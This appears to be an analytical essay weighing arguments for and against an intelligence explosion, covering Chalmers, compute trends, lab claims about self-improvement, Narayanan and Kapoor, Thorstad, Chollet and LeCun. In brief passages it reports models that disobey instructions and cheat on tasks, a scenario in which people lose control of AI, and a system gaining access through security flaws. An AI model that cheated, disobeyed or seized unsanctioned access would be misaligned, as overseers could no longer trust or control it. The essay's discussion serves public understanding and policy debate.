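Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", though a longer quotation on Bookmate adds a condition, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few sentences into an explicit argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses three terms:

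- AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

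It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next system.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would have no real understanding. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does.

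The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, since improving the process would not give parents cleverer children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. However, some researchers doubt that systems trained on human text can go beyond human ideas.

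The third premise contains Good's explosion. Let $I_0$ be the intelligence of the human designers, and suppose their first AI+ is $\delta$ times as intelligent as they are. If every system can design a successor at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself, then after $n$ generations

$$I_n \ge \delta^n I_0$$

If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last ($\delta = 1.1$), the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who began the process.

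### The premise that carries the weight

The third premise assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and diminishing returns the most serious way for it to fail. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Together these gains would come to only about 21 per cent, leaving a machine slightly cleverer than its makers. Gains that stay proportionate could also start at 10 per cent, so an early success cannot show whether later gains will shrink.

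Chalmers thinks that returns could just as well grow. The difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have invented nothing of importance. But Turing built on the work of earlier mathematicians and had engineers to work with, which weakens the example. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, considers a general form of this objection, that only a whole civilisation could create something cleverer than a human. She replies that AlphaGo surpassed centuries of human play in days by playing against itself. However, a Go program finds out for certain whether it has won as soon as a game ends, and AI research has no equivalent test. A better reply is that the "designer" in the argument need not be a single mind, since a company could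 run many copies of its best system at once.

The argument also doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability that amplifies itself, provided that the other abilities we care about rise with it. His example is programming, and most people who hold the view today are thinking of a similar ability, skill at AI research. Focusing on a specific ability makes the argument easier to test, but a system could become superb at training models and still be poor at biology or politics. In that case, the intelligence explosion would not produce a superintelligence in the broad sense.

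Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not show that superintelligence will come within years. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. One reason to expect faster steps is what he calls the speed explosion, an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on:

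$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

In theory, speed would become infinite after four years. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks the process might still raise speed and intelligence far beyond human levels. The calculation also assumes that producing a new chip requires only thought. If factories and experiments do not speed up along with the designers, the later steps take much longer than calculated.

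Whether an explosion would happen at all therefore depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true, while its date depends mostly on how soon AI can do research as well as people can. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, because people or AI systems might choose not to build a successor.

### Why progress need not stop at the human level

It would be a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence possible. Progress may still plateau, though, if the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be of much use. For example, small errors in a weather forecast grow over time, and thinking harder does not remove them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that such limits exist but argues that people are not close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs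 predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other entrants predicted events 100 days ahead. Few of these amateurs had special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also beat professional intelligence analysts who had classified information. If people differ this much, human ability in general is unlikely to be at the ceiling. The paper also notes that experts improve only where they get clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and stockbrokers mostly do not. Self-improving AI systems depend on verifiers for the same reason.

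Genewein and colleagues also think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. They list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power.

- Input and output are fast. A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once.
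- Memory can be far larger than a person's. Current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- A system does not depend on one body. Its operator can move it to a faster or more efficient computer.
- Copies are exact. An operator can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, then pause or restart the copies as needed.
- Copies can share what they learn. They can exchange records of their experience and even the adjustments that training makes to their weights.

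The last two matter most for an intelligence explosion. Raising and educating a scientist takes over twenty years, and the scientist can then pass on only a little of what they know through lectures and papers. Once a company has one AI system that can do a scientist's work, it can run as many copies as its computers can support.

However, a million copies of one system would be less useful than a million different scientists, because the copies would tend to share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues add that a system cannot always learn how to act from a record of what another system did, and that digital hardware may use more energy than an analogue device like the brain.

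### Ten billion times the computing power

The number of copies depends on how much computing power is available and how efficiently programs use it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which means that a developer can match an older result with a third of the computing power needed a year earlier. Together these give

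$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten times a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by $10^{10}$, or ten billion. That would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today.

Small differences in the yearly rate have large effects over a decade, so without the rounding the total would be about 32 billion. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithmic progress, sixfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows what happens if one trend stops and the other two continue.

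| What stops | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25 times, rounded to 10 | 10 billion times |
| Hardware gets no better for its price | 7.5 times | About 560 million times |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5 times | About 3.4 million times |
| Algorithms get no more efficient | 3.75 times | About 550,000 times |

Of the three trends, investment seems the most likely to stall, since spending cannot keep more than doubling every year for long. Genewein and colleagues consider that case, using a cautious assumption that the computing cost of a given job would still fall fourfold each year. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about 15,000 dollars in eight years and just under 1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could afford what only a few large companies can afford now, even if the best systems never improved. These figures may still be too optimistic,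 because researchers need computers to test new algorithms, and a halt in investment would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

Ability may grow much more slowly than effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds one fixed step of ability, progress is steady but slow, with ten steps in ten years. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it rises ten billion times over the same period. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell which is closer to the truth. Formulas that relate computing power to test results have predicted the results of new models well over limited ranges, but some have failed. The projected growth in effective compute is therefore good evidence that AI as capable as today's will become abundant, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence will follow. Genewein and colleagues think the current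 approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

### Who holds the view now, and what they claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". How much that means depends on the definition. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic reports that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The company has not said how close it is to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that the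 looser kind of self-improvement has gone on for years, since developers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). In September 2026, it announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. The 2028 date is a company target, so it does not show that a fully automated researcher is feasible. Even if OpenAI meets the target, the system would fall short of superintelligence, which would follow quickly only if automated researchers can keep producing better successors.

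*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further and describes the whole sequence in a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI first takes over programming, then research, and its successors become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and people lose control, and another in which the leading developers slow down. Genewein and colleagues place it among the forecasts that extend the trends of the past decade and so sound like science fiction. It is useful because it gives a specific order of events that readers can compare with what happens. But a detailed story can seem more probable than it is, even though every added event is one more thing that has to come true.

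Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the boldest and least precise statement. He wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving", and added that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. He gave no date in the remarks that Outlook India quotes. The outlet points out that an executive's assessment does not prove that superintelligence is here or inevitable.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) presents the most careful version of this case. Its 22 authors, all writing in a personal capacity, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI research could become fully automated within a few years. Thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems, and automation could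 add the equivalent of millions more, with AI systems helping to build better successors. Years of progress might then take months or less. One estimate in the paper is that progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The paper presents an intelligence explosion as a possibility that governments should prepare for. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper warns that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), Chan and colleagues say the explosion has not begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. They also note that models still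 disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and that training a large model takes three months or more.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the five-week estimate. At ten times today's pace, the field would make about two and a half years' worth of progress during a single three-month training run. Either training would have to become much faster, or most of the progress would have to come from changes that do not require a large new model, such as better post-training or better harnesses.

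### What company leaders stand to gain

Many of these people sell AI. A company that seems close to superintelligence can attract investors, customers and staff, and it loses little if the date slips. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that readers should take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt", but says that people outside the companies share the view. In 2025, Hinton and Bengio both thought superintelligence could come in as little as five years. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53 per cent gave an intelligence explosion at least even odds. Hastings-Woodhouse was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and so has its own interest in the subject, but neither the two scientists' estimates nor the survey result depends on the institute.

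The policies that Chan and colleagues recommend also count against the idea that the whole case is advertising. They want auditors inside AI companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, and a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Companies do not usually promote a product by asking for such restrictions. But a company already ahead might benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, so this evidence is only suggestive.

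The reply therefore answers the charge that the belief is only salesmanship. It does less to show that the belief is true, because outsiders rely on much of the same evidence as the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". When Hinton or Bengio cites Anthropic's 26 per cent, he is giving an independent judgement of the company's own measurement. Outsiders may have even less to go on in future, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use, out of public view.

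Independent experts who take self-improving AI seriously also disagree about how fast it would improve. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, who thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but slow improvement is more likely, with AI becoming a little more useful to AI researchers at each step.

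## The case that progress will be gradual and take decades

The slow improvement Christiano expects could still end in superintelligence. Some researchers go further than he does and doubt that an AI system could skip the slow parts by improving itself. They agree that AI will become very capable and change most kinds of work, but they expect this to take decades.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

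The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both changed society profoundly, but over decades and through the choices of many people and organisations. In a slide version of the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages and lists what slows it down.

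1. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Researchers tend to herd around whatever already works, which delays the discovery of something different.
2. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an editor that writes code. A model that succeeds most of the time is not yet reliable enough for many uses, and removing the last failures is slow work.
3. In early adoption, people learn what the product is good for. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns hold it back.
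4. In adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the product.

Narayanan considers adaptation the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, he illustrated this with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept everything else, which brought little benefit. The main gain came from putting power wherever the work needed it and arranging the building around an assembly line. This change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and took 40 years.

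In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Narayanan's slides show the profession projected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests this is because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Tests of AI have the same problem, since a model can pass the bar exam but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues more generally that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

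These examples are good evidence that AI will take a long time to transform the economy. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own models the day they are ready. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 were using agents that wrote whole files. That change took a few years, compared with 40 for the factories. Slow change at first could also be followed by very unusual change. The essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI resembles earlier technologies.

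Narayanan answers the first of these objections by arguing that adoption also limits invention. He says developers have used up most of what a model can learn from the internet, so AI must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people let it work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to drive on real roads to meet the rare situations they handled badly, and companies could put more cars on the roads only as they became safer.

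### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea that intelligence determines what AI can do to the world. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that fears about AGI often confuse the two, and that separating them removes the reason to expect a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. A highly intelligent system with no access to money, laboratories or other computers has little power, and people decide how much access to give it.

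The distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether an AI system could gain power that nobody meant to give it. A system good enough at finding security flaws might obtain access by itself, so whether people keep control still depends partly on the system's capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not fix human ability. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but can do vastly more, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools, so the two expect it to raise human performance along with its own. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

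In a set of slides, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance and claims that most tasks are not like chess. In chess, people are limited by how many moves they can calculate, so a computer can far outperform them. Writing has intrinsic limits, since there may be no such thing as a business letter a thousand times better than a good one. Medical research is limited by knowledge that nobody has yet and that thinking harder will not supply.

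Narayanan and Kapoor have drawn two testable predictions from this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savannah put no pressure on humans to become perfect forecasters, so it would be odd if they were close to the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Alexander assumes the biological picture of ability that they reject. They say forecasting depends on data and training, and that fairly simple tools let an expert team extract almost everything the data contain. Whether that is true depends on how predictable the subject is, so it may hold for elections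 but not for, say, the behaviour of new materials. The second prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so an AI system could beat professionals at ordinary persuasion without refuting it.

### What Narayanan says about 2026

The September 2025 guide said that the thesis would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. It argued that most of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. By July 2026, Narayanan was more guarded. He told an audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. This qualification matters because the opposing side predicts that kind of discontinuity. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

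In September, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan argued that they did not show that an intelligence explosion was close. Handing a task to AI is different from fully automating it, and automating every task in a process is different from automating the process itself. Even an automated process might not produce faster progress, and faster progress might not lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's own chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was zero.

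He offers software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, he says, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over the tasks people can specify and people keeping the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

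The precedent deserves weight because it concerns the same kind of worker and nearly the same tools. But the argument depends on the assumption that AI cannot learn work that nobody can specify. Language models already do many things that nobody could write down as rules, such as judging whether a paragraph sounds rude. Narayanan also wants people to remain a bottleneck because that keeps them in control. He would have governments regulate any closed loop in which AI builds AI, though there would be little need for such regulation if the loop could never work.

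### Do ideas get harder to find?

Narayanan mentions a further reason for caution, that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split the rate of progress in a field into two factors:

$$\text{rate of progress} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

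Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling stayed fairly steady from the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as much research effort. Research productivity had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, progress would have kept slowing. Bloom and colleagues also found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole.

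If AI research behaves the same way, each improvement will make the next one harder, and a growing workforce of AI systems may only keep progress steady. However, the chip figures do not rule out acceleration. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of density. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling of density would have let about twice as many of them run, and effort would have grown much faster than productivity fell.

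That reply works only if programs can supply everything that counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people's time. Extra researchers without extra equipment would probably have contributed much less.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes declining productivity part of a broader criticism. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported well enough. The kind of growth matters here. Let $x$ be a system's ability and $k$ a constant. In exponential growth, ability rises by the same percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with ability:

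$$\text{exponential: } \frac{dx}{dt} = kx \qquad\qquad \text{hyperbolic: } \frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2$$

A system that starts at $x = 1$ and initially improves at 10 per cent a year ($k = 0.1$) would be about 2.7 times as capable after ten years of exponential growth. With hyperbolic growth, its ability after $t$ years would be $1/(1 - 0.1t)$. It would double after five years, reach ten times its starting level after nine, and become infinite at ten, which nothing in nature does. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and note that friction in finite systems normally bends the curve into an S shape long before the singularity.

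Thorstad argues that the main philosophical defences do not provide the strong evidence that such a strong assumption needs. Harris writes in *Summary*, an account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, that Thorstad accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine might become 10 per cent better at design while its successors gained far less than 10 per cent in intelligence. Harris reports that Thorstad also examined Bostrom's examples in *Superintelligence* and argued that many plausibly describe rapid improvement but give no reason to expect it. Others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we might be one software insight away from an intelligence explosion.

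This is a fair criticism of arguments that derive a prediction from a definition, but it leaves open how far growth would go before it slowed. An S-shaped curve can rise a long way before it flattens. The system in the example above would become ten times as capable as it was at the start before infinite quantities became relevant. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when the friction would begin in AI research, because the automation of that research has barely started. Thorstad wrote before researchers had measured this automation much, and better data could in principle meet his demand.

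### Chollet's argument from surroundings

François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his summary, quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve little more. On this view, there is no general intelligence to increase, because every intelligence is specialised for the situation it developed in.

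This argument has some merit, since a physicist born 20,000 years ago would have discovered no physics. But human brains evolved for survival in small groups of hunters, and people have since landed on the Moon, so a brain can be useful far outside the conditions that shaped it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn physics, which suggests that the brain is sometimes the bottleneck.

Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments, that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own. The same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out powered flight in 1900. Chollet said only that a single brain could not do it "on its own", which leaves open what many minds could do together.

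Chollet's best evidence is science, a self-improving system in which discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, and these lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress had been roughly linear. He attributed this to bottlenecks elsewhere, diminishing returns, and reactions from the surrounding world. As a field grows, for example, its members must spend more time learning what others know and coordinating with them.

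Chollet's conclusion depends on how one measures progress, because there is no agreed unit of scientific discovery. It also depends on the period one considers. Over the past century, living standards in the richest countries have grown at a fairly steady rate, which fits his view. But they had hardly grown for several thousand years before they began to rise much faster after about 1800, so civilisation, which he describes as a self-improving system, has accelerated at least once. Science has also always depended on the slow training of people, a limit that an AI workforce would remove while leaving others in place.

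Chollet has since changed his view of general intelligence somewhat, though not obviously his view of an intelligence explosion. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, recorded while he worked at Google, he said that language models would never be truly intelligent but that other approaches to AI might be. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI. That aim is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his essay's claim that general intelligence does not exist, but it is consistent with the rest of the essay, because a system as adaptable as a person could still improve at the steady pace he sees in science.

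### What faster thinking cannot hurry

Peter Bentley makes a more practical version of Chollet's point about surroundings. He argues that a recursively self-improving system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in real settings. According to Live Science, he points out that computer systems have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks the hard part is for AI to do the research that leads to a better successor and to stop depending on human expertise and physical infrastructure.

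His demand is too strict as a condition for any self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero became much better at Go on fixed hardware, without interacting with the physical world. Ten more years of algorithmic progress at its recent rate would also multiply effective compute about 59,000 times with no new chips, although that progress might slow without larger computers. Gains beyond that point require new factories, power stations and chips, which take years to build however good the design is.

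The need for real-world tests is a greater obstacle in other fields, such as drug development. The figures below for human trials are typical ones from the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Step | Typical length | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule and testing it in cells and animals | Several years | The choice of target and the design of the molecule; cells and animals still take their own time to respond |
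| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit and side effects, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Planning, the choice of patients and analysis |
| Phase 3: benefit and rarer harms, in 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Planning and analysis, but not the time patients must be observed |
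| Review by the regulator | Six to ten months | Most of the reading and checking, if the regulator allows it |

To learn whether a drug protects people for two years, doctors must give it to them and wait two years. Suppose a project takes four years of thinking and six of waiting. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast overall. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues similarly that the economy's hardest problems limit what AI can transform.

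Better thinking can also reduce the number of failures. About 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, a third of those pass Phase 2, and between 25 and 30 per cent of those pass Phase 3, so around one in fifteen gets through all three. An AI system that picked better candidates would yield more drugs from the same number of trials, although each trial would take as long as before. Some of the delay is also a matter of choice. In 2020, companies developed COVID-19 vaccines and got them authorised in under a year by overlapping steps that normally follow one another and manufacturing doses before they knew the trial results. It helped that the virus was infecting people quickly enough to show whether the vaccines worked.

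AI research on software has hardly any steps like a Phase 3 drug trial. An experiment usually consists of changing some code, training a small model and measuring the result, which may take hours and doesn't require waiting for patients to recover or regulators to give approval. Researchers do need scarce computing power, and a large training run takes months, but the time it takes to develop a drug is a poor guide to how fast AI could get better at AI research. This is the most serious weakness in the case for gradual progress, because an intelligence explosion would begin with AI research on software.

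Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that a system improved in this way would lack experience of the world outside the computer. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of data by training on data that AI systems generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. For mathematics and programming, simulation needs few resources and automatic checks are good. For medicine, the simulation would have to predict how a human body responds to a new molecule, and making it accurate enough would take many experiments. A software loop might therefore produce a system far better than any person at designing AI before the results of that system's first drug trial were available.

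## The case that the present approach to AI cannot produce new concepts

The dispute so far has been about speed. A third group of researchers doubts that AI built in the present way could do the most original part of research, however long it had. They say it cannot form new concepts, and that more data and computing power will not change this. Most of their arguments concern language models, so they might not apply to a different design. A few concern every machine that learns from data, or every computer, and if one of those is right, changing the design would not help.

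### Prediction without a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that language models learn too little about the world because they learn it from text. People seldom write down that a cup pushed off a table will fall, because everyone already knows it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed giving AI a "world model", which predicts how the system's actions would change its surroundings. The system would learn much of this from video. It would predict a summary of what happens next, leaving out details that nobody could forecast, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Before acting, it could compare the predicted results of different plans.

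The argument assumes that a system can learn to predict text without building a model of what the text describes, which isn't always true. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. But a list of moves completely determines an Othello position, while text about the world leaves most of the world out.

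LeCun has also argued from the way language models write, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is then

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 500 tokens has a chance of less than 1 per cent. This argument is weaker because it assumes that no error can be undone. A model can recover from an error in a program by running it, reading the error message and rewriting the faulty line.

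The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a different objection since the 1990s. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who sees these examples infers that the output always matches the input, and copies 1111 as 1111. Given 1111, the network produced 1110, because no example had a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks generalise among cases like those they have seen, but do not reliably learn rules that hold for any input. He favours combining them with programs that manipulate symbols.

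Today's language models can copy a word that was not in their training data and can write a symbolic program when a task requires one, so they no longer have that failure. The general worry remains relevant to new concepts, which by definition lie outside the training data.

### Theories that go against the data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI keeps its beliefs in proportion to the data, whereas discoverers often hold a belief that the existing data seem to contradict and then find or create data that support it. Their main example is powered flight.

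Around 1900, anyone who weighed the failed attempts and trusted the experts would have thought human flight very unlikely. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds and that the heaviest ones struggle to take off, which made a machine carrying a man seem impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin were just as dismissive. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after a crash, and Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

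Felin and Holweg argue that a system that predicts from past data cannot start as the Wright brothers did, with a belief that determined which data they looked for. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided the question into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes, sizes and angles, and found that Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied birds, but looked at how a bird positions its wings in a turn rather than how much it weighs.

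The example supports Felin and Holweg's argument less than it seems to. LeConte's figures showed what muscles can lift, which is weak evidence about engines, and Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before he died. The data were therefore stronger evidence against LeConte's generalisation than against flight, and someone reasoning well about causes could have reached the Wrights' conclusion from the same facts. Felin and Holweg also admit that they picked a favourable case, and that it is hard to tell a deluded belief from one ahead of its time; many inventors who were as confident as the Wrights turned out to be wrong.

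They also offer a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would reject Galileo's view and probably endorse the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology. This assumes that a model repeats whatever claim is most common in its training text. That is a fair description of a model that only imitates text, but developers now also reward models for answers that pass a check. By 1633, Johannes Kepler had published tables based on a Sun-centred system that predicted the planets' positions better than older tables. Rewarding a system for accurate predictions would therefore have tended to favour the minority view.

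Felin and Holweg's comparison with children is harder to answer. A child hears roughly 36.5 million words in five years, while the models of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, some 350,000 times as many. Children evidently have something that lets them learn from far less data, although it may have evolved over millions of years.

Other parts of their case are out of date. They said that language models repeat memorised answers and cannot solve new problems, and cited Chollet's ARC test, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. Felin and Holweg allowed that future systems might acquire the abilities they described, and they value formulating a problem above solving one posed by someone else. *Simulated Reasoning is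 Reasoning* (2026) finds them unclear about how AI's processes relate to reasoning, and warns that merely pointing out differences from human thought can lead people to underestimate these machines.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list a related hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", among the possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. It comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force and cause from their experience of the physical world, then wrote about them. A model that learns from those writings gets the concepts ready-made. It may recombine them with superhuman speed and memory but be unable to form a new one from raw observations. Lerchner himself argues more strongly that computation alone cannot discover basic concepts without an agent that has experiences and connects symbols to reality.

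Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but no human could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries and many new observations to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would give the model the observations and ask for the next step.

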